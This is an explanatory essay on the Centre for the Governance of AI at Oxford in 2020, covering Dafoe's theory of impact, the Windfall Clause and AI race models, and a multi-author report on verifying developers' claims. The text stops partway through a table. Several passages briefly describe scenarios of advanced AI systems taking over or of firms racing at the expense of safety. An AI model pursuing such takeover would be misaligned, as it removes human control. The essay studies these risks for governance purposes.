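# AI Governance Organizations in 2020: GovAI at Oxford and Its Contemporaries

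## What was GovAI in 2020, and how did it expect its research to matter?

In 2020, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced artificial intelligence. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to work on big questions about humanity's prospects. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI in 2018 and directed it. By GovAI's own account, it succeeded two earlier groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale.

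James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, paid for FHI's first years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the FHI researcher Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Funding became much easier to get after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, became a bestseller. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute had grown to around 40 staff by just before the pandemic. GovAI eventually became its largest team. In 2020 GovAI thanked three funders of its own: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies) and the European Research Council.

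*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the research agenda that gave the field its first plan, defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. "Advanced" meant substantially more capable and dangerous than any system that existed at the time, four years before ChatGPT. The field was therefore more speculative than the term now suggests, when it calls to mind chatbot rules and company compliance departments. The related field of AI safety dealt with the technical question of how to build advanced systems, while governance researchers would study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them.

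To show why this was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that within a year a leading lab concludes that a big push, lasting 6 to 24 months, would give it superhuman abilities in areas like cyber-operations, persuasion or perhaps AI research itself. He asked what anyone should advise the lab to do, and what agreements would keep rival firms and countries from racing it. He thought the stakes included entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers and human extinction, and that scholars were paying the problem almost no attention.

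### Size and output

GovAI reported nine core researchers for 2020, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators, mostly people with jobs elsewhere who often wrote with its staff. It listed two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus on AI in China and five op-eds or blog posts. For 2019 it had reported seven core researchers, 16 affiliates, one major report and nine academic publications. The group was growing, but the publication counts slightly overstate its AI research. Five papers for a February 2020 conference appear in both years' lists, and four of the 2020 entries are not about AI. Their subjects include women's suffrage as a cause of peace between democracies, and how to trace a genetically engineered pathogen to its maker.

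In 2020, GovAI's affiliates worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub, several universities and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization in Washington. As a result, GovAI's papers on how AI companies ought to behave were often co-written by employees of AI companies. These employees brought knowledge that wasn't available in published sources, but their involvement also raised an obvious question about independence, which came up openly a year later.

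Much of GovAI's work in 2020 was practical. That year NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every submitted paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. Most computer scientists had never written one, so Carolyn Ashurst, Markus Anderljung and colleagues wrote a guide for them. The conference received roughly 12,000 abstracts, and the guide drew more than 14,000 views, a large number for a policy document, though page views don't measure whether the statements improved.

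In "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", Dafoe and seven co-authors, six of them at DeepMind, argued that AI researchers should make cooperation a field in its own right, studying how to build machines that can find mutually beneficial arrangements with people and other machines, and that help people find them with each other. In "The Logic of Strategic Assets", Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe asked what makes goods "strategic", meaning that they deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. As well as military usefulness, the common answer, they considered whether a good has effects beyond its buyers and sellers that private firms will neglect, and whether rival states compete over it. They hoped that a clearer test would steer policymakers away from needlessly hostile industrial policies.

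The rest of the list includes the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI firms to share enormous future profits, as well as a submission on the European Commission's AI plans and a contribution to a 59-author report on how to check developers' claims. Ben Garfinkel, also at GovAI, spent part of the year questioning the standard case for worrying about AI. In a long podcast interview, he argued that the classic arguments for catastrophe rely on vague terms and toy thought experiments, and in an essay he examined the claim that economic history points to explosive growth. He still thought that work on AI governance was worth doing.

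### The pandemic and the hiring freeze

GovAI held its public events in Oxford in 2019. In 2020 it ran webinars with more prominent guests. Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz discussed COVID-19 and the economics of AI, and Noah Feldman discussed the design of Facebook's Oversight Board.

The pandemic also gave GovAI a use for one of its more abstract ideas. Governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person, and critics feared that the same apps would track everybody. Toby Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in the Washington Post that good design could reduce this trade-off. An app can check on the phone itself whether it has been near an infected person's phone, and warn the owner without revealing her movements to officials. They called the general approach "structured transparency", meaning careful control over who can see what, when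 and how.

In a companion paper, Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues broke the idea into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process data without seeing it, and output privacy keeps the result from revealing more than intended. Input and output verification let the recipient trust the data and the calculation. Flow governance determines who may change the rules. They argued that the usual objections, that data is easy to copy once shared and hard to separate from other data that should have stayed private, are less fundamental than they look.

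Lockdown's effect on FHI itself is harder to measure. FHI relied on conversation, and Sandberg describes desks crammed into every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only. A reviewer who compared AI safety groups for donors at the end of 2020 suspected that the pandemic had made FHI's two-year Research Scholars Programme for young researchers less effective, because the institute favoured informal networking over formal management. This was an outsider's guess, but it fits Sandberg's later admission that FHI outgrew its informal structure and somewhat failed to replace it.

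A second constraint was the Faculty of Philosophy's freeze on fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute, which very probably began in 2020 but too late to explain much about that year's output. The institute's closing statement and Sandberg's history both date the freeze to 2020, but in nearly the same words, so they count as one source. The journalist Ough, who interviewed many former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. Ough sent the university detailed questions but received only a general statement. GovAI's annual report is consistent with a late start, since the group took on visiting researchers and a project manager during 2020 and still planned to hire more researchers in 2021.

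### Dafoe's theory of impact

GovAI had nine people. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, its director explained how he thought their papers would make a difference (Dafoe 2020). The essay became the most highly voted post of September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a main moral priority and therefore worry about existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

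Dafoe began with three ways to picture advanced AI. Many longtermists started from the superintelligence perspective, in which one or a few AI agents are vastly more capable than any human. On this view, the main tasks are to make the agent safe, stop developers from cutting corners in a race to build it, and decide who controls it afterwards. Dafoe accepted that such an agent could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but he thought a catastrophe could also happen without one.

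In the ecology perspective, a varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, instead surpasses what people can do collectively, and no identifiable day marks the machines' takeover. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane systems could cut workers' share of income, make surveillance and repression cheap, concentrate markets and shift military power. Dafoe thought this view was closest to that of most economists and policy analysts.

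How researchers picture AI affects which risks they look for. People usually sort AI risks into misuse, where somebody does harm with a system, and accidents, where a system does harm that its developers could have prevented. In both cases someone is to blame, and a better or more careful person would have averted the harm just before it happened. Dafoe added structural risks, where neither is true. His example was the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change without any one person or group being to blame. His AI examples included better sensors that weaken deterrence by making nuclear submarines easier to find, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up anything they value that does not help them compete.

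Some of these scenarios would not kill everyone directly, but Dafoe argued that indirect causes can matter as much as direct ones, just as a campaign against smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than chemotherapy does. If the danger comes from superintelligence, and soon, the field should concentrate on the handful of groups likely to build it, but if the danger is spread across many scenarios, the field needs economists, lawyers and specialists in nuclear strategy. Dafoe wanted a broad portfolio, a "metropolis" rather than an island, because he was unsure which future was coming.

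He then gave a two-stage account of how research has effects. At some point, powerful people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state will make important decisions about AI. Research done beforehand produces assets that help them decide well. These assets include technical solutions and insights, but also competent advisers, a shared sense of the danger, and the credibility that gets experts a hearing.

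Under what Dafoe called the product model, the value of research lies in its written answers to specific questions. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product is for. He thought it badly undervalued AI governance research, estimating that "perhaps ~80%" of the value there came from everything besides the written answers: the expertise researchers gain, authority for people with thoughtful views, a larger network, and the training and placing of junior staff. He called this broader view the field-building model. In a footnote to the Future of Humanity Institute version of the essay, he gave the written product a larger share of the value in AI safety, though still under half.

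Dafoe still thought that AI governance would do best by aiming at good research. Governments take the same approach to basic science, funding each proposal on its merits even though much of the public benefit is a trained workforce and spin-off firms.

Dafoe's main evidence was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that they would need global control. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have specified in advance, such as Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe, the technical details of making a bomb, and the characters of a few officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard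 Baruch, who presented the American position, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concluded that a blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail. It is more useful for a field to prepare people who know the subject, can adapt, and are trusted by the people making the decisions.

### How well does the argument hold?

The 80% is Dafoe's judgment, and he did not claim to have data for it. It is not obvious what data could test the figure, because the two shares are hard to separate. Researchers earn authority by writing good papers, so bad papers would undermine the 80% as well.

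The figure is also convenient for the person offering it. Dafoe fairly remarked that researchers promote the product model because it helps them win grants. But the field-building model helps them too, since it counts almost any grant that pays a salary in the field as a partial success, whatever the research finds. A larger, more respected field is an asset only if its views about AI are roughly right. If they were wrong, the field's authority would do harm, and the model doesn't account for this.

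The nuclear case supports a weaker claim than the one Dafoe drew from it. Oppenheimer and Bush had the expertise and their plan got a serious hearing, but international control still failed. Prepared experts may be necessary, but they were far from sufficient, and this is a single case that Dafoe chose himself. The best thing the experts produced was also a written report, which is a little awkward for his argument. Dafoe partly anticipated this in another footnote, where he allowed that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and demands a written solution. The 80% is therefore most defensible as a claim about an early stage of the field.

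Readers of the essay raised two other objections. One reader questioned whether "AI governance" is a category at all, since people steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligence seem to have little in common with people writing policies to protect equality from ordinary AI. A respondent answered that the field was young, that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, and that the expertise overlapped, since anyone studying either problem might want to know how earlier powerful technologies such as nuclear weapons came into use. The critic doubted that nuclear history would help much with understanding inequality. The respondent eventually agreed that sub-fields should form with time, and endorsed as a favourite definition "all the non-technical stuff" that AI risk requires people to sort out. The critic accepted this only as a handy label. That seems right, because the field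 in 2020 was united more by a set of people and a shared worry than by a subject matter.

The critic's other objection was to the claim that competition erodes safety. Competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay for safety, and makers of cars and baby products advertise it for that reason. The critic agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but because unsafe AI harms third parties. If it endangered only its developers and their customers, the critic saw no great problem.

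Dafoe conceded that harm to third parties makes things much worse, and admitted that he had used his terms somewhat loosely. By "safety" he meant only the part of safety that does not help a developer win. He then defined competitive pressure more exactly, as the slope of *p*, a developer's chance of winning, with respect to *x*, the amount it invests in winning, while its rival's investment stays fixed. When one side is far ahead, or the result is mostly luck, the slope is nearly flat and extra investment barely raises *p*. When the two are closely matched, the slope can be steep, and each developer moves resources into the race from everything else it cares about. This happens even if each risks only itself, just as rational bidders waste resources in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their own bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Because each developer's gain in *p* is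 the other's loss, together they invest too much in winning.

The reply works, but if safety means whatever does not help anyone win, then it is nearly true by definition that fiercer competition reduces it. Theory cannot settle how much of what makes AI safe also makes it sell. Customers do not always pay for safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took it, according to another exchange under the essay.

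### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left the university in 2021. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the immediate reason was that DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford post. Sandberg says more bluntly that GovAI left to escape the philosophy administration's bureaucratic restrictions. The two explanations are compatible, since the job offer forced the decision and GovAI itself listed "much lower administrative overhead" among the attractions of independence. It also pointed out that most of its members already worked elsewhere.

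One reader immediately questioned whether a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could do honest research on whether governments should regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that its policy work had seldom taken sides on whether there should be more or less regulation, and that people with a clear conflict would step back from the decision in question. The first part of that answer is not very reassuring, because a critic would expect a conflicted organization to be reluctant to judge companies. GovAI later published a policy on conflicts of interest, and its leadership also changed. In the first announcement, Dafoe was to continue as co-leader. When GovAI relaunched later in 2021, Garfinkel led it as acting director and Dafoe, by then head of DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, was its president, in an advisory role.

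Most of the 2020 team stayed. Anderljung became head of policy and Alexis Carlier head of strategy. Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart and Eoghan Stafford, who had arrived as visitors in 2020, joined the core staff, and Shevlane was about to join. Jade Leung, who had left during 2020, and Baobao Zhang, who had gone to Cornell, remained as affiliates. Dafoe's move was a success by his own theory, because it put someone trained in the field where decisions about AI are made. The reader who complained saw that same move as the problem, and both views could be right.

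FHI stayed behind and shrank. Its staff blamed the faculty, and invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. Ough also reports that the university found FHI hard to deal with, since FHI staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook. The Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group with more conventional academic habits, survived in the same faculty when FHI did not. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 in a letter criticizing Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in that relationship.

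In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision.

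GovAI has done far better on its own. By 2024 it was working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Dafoe had expected this sort of work, a written product for a defined problem, to become more valuable as the field matured. In 2025 GovAI took its largest group of year-long visitors so far and opened a London office, and it planned a bigger presence in Washington. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the organization was founded ten years earlier on the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades, and describes that premise as speculative then and no longer in question.

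GovAI also still runs training programmes, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents a cohort that finished in April 2026. Alumni who moved on in 2025 went to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. If the field-building model is right, those appointments matter more than the reports. But GovAI chose these examples itself, and people who can win a competitive fellowship might have got such jobs without it.

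## What was the Windfall Clause, and why did the field turn to lawyers?

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises, while it is still of ordinary size, to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report, defines "enormous" profits as about 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues could find no company in history that had earned that much. They thought such profits unlikely but possible, because AI that could do most human jobs would move income from workers to the AI's owners, and a few firms might own most of it.

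Firms need to make the promise early, because a firm gives up very little by pledging part of a trillion dollars it has no realistic prospect of earning, but has a strong reason to refuse once it expects the money. Readers of Cullen O'Keefe's forum summary, *FHI Report*, traced the basic idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and his five co-authors added a formula and an argument that company directors could lawfully agree to it. O'Keefe's contact address in the report was already at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the work, another example of GovAI's closeness to the companies it studied.

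### The formula

The Windfall Clause works like income tax brackets. A firm divides its annual pre-tax profit by gross world product, and each slice of the result carries its own rate. O'Keefe and colleagues gave illustrative rates and applied them to an imaginary company earning $5 trillion in 2060, assuming a gross world product of $268 trillion that year (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Share of that slice donated | Slice in the example | Donation |
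|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

*The Windfall Clause* sets out six aims for the formula. Anyone should be able to check what a firm owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, since a trillion dollars may look modest in 2060 (scale-sensitivity), and it should be large enough to matter (adequacy). Firms should start paying small sums well before a windfall (pre-windfall commitment), partly because a company that has paid for years will struggle to convince a court that it never meant the promise. Earning more should always leave a firm with more after it pays (incentive alignment), which rules out sudden jumps in the amount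 owed. Signing should not put a firm at a crippling disadvantage to rivals that haven't signed (competitiveness).

In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world product. World product in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so the threshold was about $117 billion. Aramco was probably still the most profitable company before tax, at roughly $190 billion or 0.16% of world product, and would have owed around $700 million. Apple, which made about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, had also crossed the threshold and would have owed about $160 million. A windfall would start at $1.17 trillion, about six times Aramco's profit.

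### Could directors lawfully sign it?

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on Delaware, the legal home of a large share of major American corporations. Directors there must act in the company's best interests, and that duty would apply to giving away a tenth of a $5 trillion profit. But under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges defer heavily to directors, even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. For charitable gifts, judges also ask whether the amount is "reasonable", using as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income.

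Payments under the Clause could easily exceed that limit. A firm earning 3% of world product would owe almost 14% of its profit. The Windfall Clause report argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it, which is the eventual payments multiplied by the chance of having to make them and discounted for the wait.

They supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. Using a discount rate of 10%, they put the present cost at $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. Their calculation is slightly off, because they multiplied by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion, well over twice Gilead's gift. A giant company could still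 afford that, and they considered a 1% chance very optimistic.

*The Windfall Clause* compares the pledge to stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, when the whole company was valued at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but what matters legally is the options' value when the directors granted them, and they were worth little then. The comparison is weaker on the benefit to the company, because the goodwill it gains from a pledge to humanity is much harder to value than an executive's work.

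No court has tested any of this. The only Delaware case on how large a gift may be, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned money for a museum. The two sides disagreed about whether the gift came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the judge approved a settlement without deciding. It might also be lawful to sign the Clause but unlawful to pay what it requires. The authors expected courts to hold a company to a bargain that was sensible when it was made, and thought judges would be reluctant to take money away from innocent recipients. They also included a short analysis of Chinese law, but warned that none of them was an expert in it.

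The argument also weakens over time. The likelier a windfall becomes, the higher the promise's expected cost at signing, so a leading AI company would find the promise harder to justify in 2026 than in 2020. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges this and calls the project time-sensitive.

### Objections

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars will try to avoid paying. It might book the profit in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but a company can only pay dividends out of what remains after its debts. Or it might sell its AI to a firm that never signed the clause, but the sale price would count as profit, and the shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

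These replies are good, but they assume that courts still work. *The Windfall Clause* admitted that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges. One of its remedies was to give the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit, but a firm willing to bribe judges seems unlikely to hand it over.

The economic objections came mostly from one reader of *FHI Report*, who had spent five years as an equity analyst. The reader cited a well-known result, named after Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, suggesting that taxing investment slows growth and so makes everyone poorer in the long run. In the reader's example, an investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after 25% went to corporate tax and 50% to the Clause, which is too little to attract investors. O'Keefe conceded that the Clause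 would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt adequately with this literature, but he still thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm. The example is harsh because the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of world product. In the 20% bracket, the same investment would return 11%.

Investors might also prefer to fund rivals that hadn't signed. To address this, the report proposed letting firms pay in shares and giving new investors a better claim on the profits. The analyst found this confusing and argued that paying in shares would make no difference, because a company can always buy shares back with cash. Giving investors priority in a bankruptcy wouldn't help either, because a bankrupt firm owes nothing under the Clause. Exempting all new shares would work, but then a startup's three founders could sign, raise money for years with exempt shares until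 the Clause covered about 1% of the company, and buy back the rest. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing a special class of nearly worthless shares at the time of signing and holding them in trust.

*The Windfall Clause* predicted that a firm that signed would gain goodwill, find recruiting easier and run less risk of heavy taxes or expropriation. The last motive had a precedent. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that grew rich selling Congolese uranium for the first atomic bombs, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare because it feared nationalization. The governor declined because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

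*The Windfall Clause* presents the commitment as a "costly signal" of good intentions that would also cost a firm almost nothing when it signs, but it can't fully be both. One commenter checked with accountants and concluded that a company would probably not have to disclose the obligation. If that is right, signing is easy, but the public has little reason to be impressed.

The report did not specify who would distribute the money. It called for a system that spends effectively, is accountable, gives everyone some say and keeps firms willing to take part, and it acknowledged that these aims can conflict. Giving firms some influence over the spending helps persuade them to sign, but it leaves power with the people whose power the Clause is meant to reduce. The report also left open whether the money would be divided by country or by person, with equal shares possible in either case.

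O'Keefe's summary also addressed whether sharing profits is as pressing as preventing human extinction, a doubt he expected from effective altruists. He argued that if someone built advanced AI mainly to serve one company's shareholders, humanity could survive and still lose most of its potential. That would also count as an existential catastrophe, but the argument doesn't resolve the doubt for people who worry mainly about extinction.

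### Would it make a race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argued that the Clause could also reduce the risk of disaster. They started from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race. Each of *n* firms has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest *c* − *s* is the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Enmity, *e*, measures how much firms mind losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

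If the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least *e*, it chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The Clause adds a share of the prize, *τ*, that the winner must donate. It also adds a number *d* for how bad the firms consider that donation, on the same scale as enmity. Winner and losers value the donated part equally, so there is less to fight over, and the firms act as if enmity had fallen to

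*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

If the firms rather like the chosen causes (*d* = 0.2) and pledge half the prize, the leader in the example raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72.

Bova and colleagues found that firms often do better by signing. In their standard case of two firms, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the model's formula gives a risk of disaster of about 23% without the Clause and zero if the firms pledge the whole prize. Both firms gain from that pledge if *d* is at most about 0.4. The race is more dangerous when there are more firms or they are more evenly matched, and firms then gain more from the Clause and will accept causes they like less. Firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead rarely want to leave once they find out.

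This result is encouraging, but it applies to a much stronger Clause than O'Keefe's. When firms sign early, only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees full safety. At a rate of 10%, roughly what the $5 trillion company would owe, the leader in the example raises its safety only from 0.4 to about 0.44. The model also assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner pays.

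Another race model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a similar result: if the rivals share the winnings equally, the range in which they rush to deploy unsafe AI disappears. But in that model the shared money goes to the loser, whereas O'Keefe wanted it to go to humanity. When a forum reader suggested that rival firms might insure each other in this way, O'Keefe replied that this might raise antitrust problems.

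### What became of the idea

O'Keefe planned to develop the proposal with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups. The Partnership published guidelines for "shared prosperity" in 2023, but these are mainly about building AI that is good for workers and their jobs, and have little to do with how a company should use windfall profits. Jason, a product manager who posted a revised version of the Clause on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, wrote that the original had "mostly sat on the shelf".

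OpenAI already had the closest thing to a windfall clause, and has since given it up. Its 2019 structure capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and said it will get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% was worth around $135 billion, so the nonprofit must have had about 26%.

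The nonprofit now gains from any success the company has, without waiting for investors to make a hundredfold return. But in a true windfall, the one scenario the Windfall Clause was for, the nonprofit probably gets far less. It would have received everything above the cap, and now it receives about a quarter, plus whatever the milestone adds.

Anthropic moved closer to the Clause in October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Including the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations, the company put the total at roughly 20% of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance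 Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues had listed a very similar variant of the Clause in 2020, in which a firm gives shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a certain level.

Anthropic's plan binds the company less firmly than a windfall clause would. The extra shares depend on the board, the plan still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, and the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. *The Windfall Clause* proposed a contract with outside recipients who could sue.

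Politicians have proposed taking the money without waiting for a pledge. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund is estimated at around $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the country about $1,000. President Trump has considered taking voluntary stakes in the companies instead.

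*Brief #12* from Windfall Trust, a research group that shares its name with one of the distribution schemes in the 2020 report, raises several problems with both plans. Only Americans would benefit, and a government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to protect that company's profits. The profits might also go to chip suppliers or to businesses that use AI, in which case shares in the labs would be the wrong thing to own.

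In 2020, O'Keefe and his co-authors preferred a voluntary pledge partly because they didn't think it politically feasible to tax an AI windfall and share it globally. They seem to have been right about global sharing, which neither American plan attempts, but to have underestimated how soon politicians would want the money. Economists have also looked mainly to the state. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares options from robot taxes to state-issued computing power. It concludes that the most promising ways to reduce inequality lastingly are to give everyone a share of capital or to tax capital to pay for a basic income.

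### The Legal Priorities Project

Most of the new work in the Windfall Clause was legal, and few people in AI governance knew any law. The Legal Priorities Project, which launched in August 2020 with O'Keefe among its founders, aimed to bring legal knowledge into the field. It grew out of a student group started at Harvard Law School in 2018. Ben Delo, who made his fortune as a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided funding.

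The founders wanted to know which legal questions matter most if future generations count as much as people alive now. They chose four areas: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design, and research into how to set legal priorities. In January 2021 they published a long agenda of open questions for legal scholars. Under Dafoe's field-building model, this work was worthwhile even if nobody used the answers, because legislators would one day need lawyers who had already thought about AI.

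By 2024, sooner than its broad agenda suggested, the group had narrowed its work to the first of the four areas and renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI. O'Keefe left OpenAI to become its director of research.

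## How did 59 authors propose to check AI developers' claims?

Most of what AI developers promised in 2020 was far vaguer than the Windfall Clause, under which a company would owe a sum that anyone could calculate. More than 80 AI organizations had published ethics principles, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had no good way to check whether a company was following them. Critics called this "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), published that April by 59 authors, proposed ten ways to make developers' claims easier to check. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technology for their safety much more than on manufacturers' publicity.

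The project began in April 2019 with a workshop of 35 people in San Francisco. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020), one of the Partnership's staff helped host it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was the first of five lead authors. Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and an eleventh, the lead author Jasmine Wang, had done part of the work there. Five worked at Google, and others came from universities, Intel, the RAND Corporation and CSET. Three GovAI researchers and six GovAI affiliates also took part.

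Only the five lead authors took responsibility for the whole text. The others had mostly written or reviewed the parts they knew about, so the long author list is better evidence of expertise than of agreement. The lead authors also admitted that women, people of colour and poorer communities had too little say at the workshop.

### From a promise to evidence

A verifiable claim is a falsifiable statement about an AI system or its development for which outsiders can weigh evidence. Brundage and colleagues did not ask for certainty or mathematical proof. They borrowed a method from nuclear and aviation engineers, who set out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

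One of their examples is a developer's claim that "user data is kept private", which is too vague to test. Differential privacy makes the claim more precise by adding random noise to hide each person's contribution to the data. In a survey, each person might flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If 30% of people would truthfully say yes, about 40% will say yes in this survey, 15% because they answered truthfully and 25% because of the second flip. The researcher can subtract the 25 points and double the result to recover the 30%, but can't be sure of any individual's true answer.

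Someone whose true answer is yes now has a 75% chance of saying yes, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. The developer can therefore make the exact claim that no answer is more than three times as likely from one person as from another. An auditor can check this claim by reading the procedure or code that adds the noise, which is the evidence, and the arithmetic, which is the argument.

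Most users can't check this themselves, and they may mean something else by "private". Differential privacy hides whether a particular person is in the data, but if the data show that smokers fall ill, an insurer still learns something about every smoker. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that narrow claims are easier to verify but people usually care more about broad ones.

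### The ten mechanisms

| Mechanism | The gap | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions** | | |
| Third-party auditing | Outsiders can't see how a company develops AI | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Red teaming, in which people play the attacker | Developers fail to foresee flaws and misuse | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little reason to look for flaws and no formal way to report them | Developers should try paying people who find them |
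| Incident sharing | A company that reports its failures bears the cost alone | Developers should share more, including through joint databases |
| **Software** | | |
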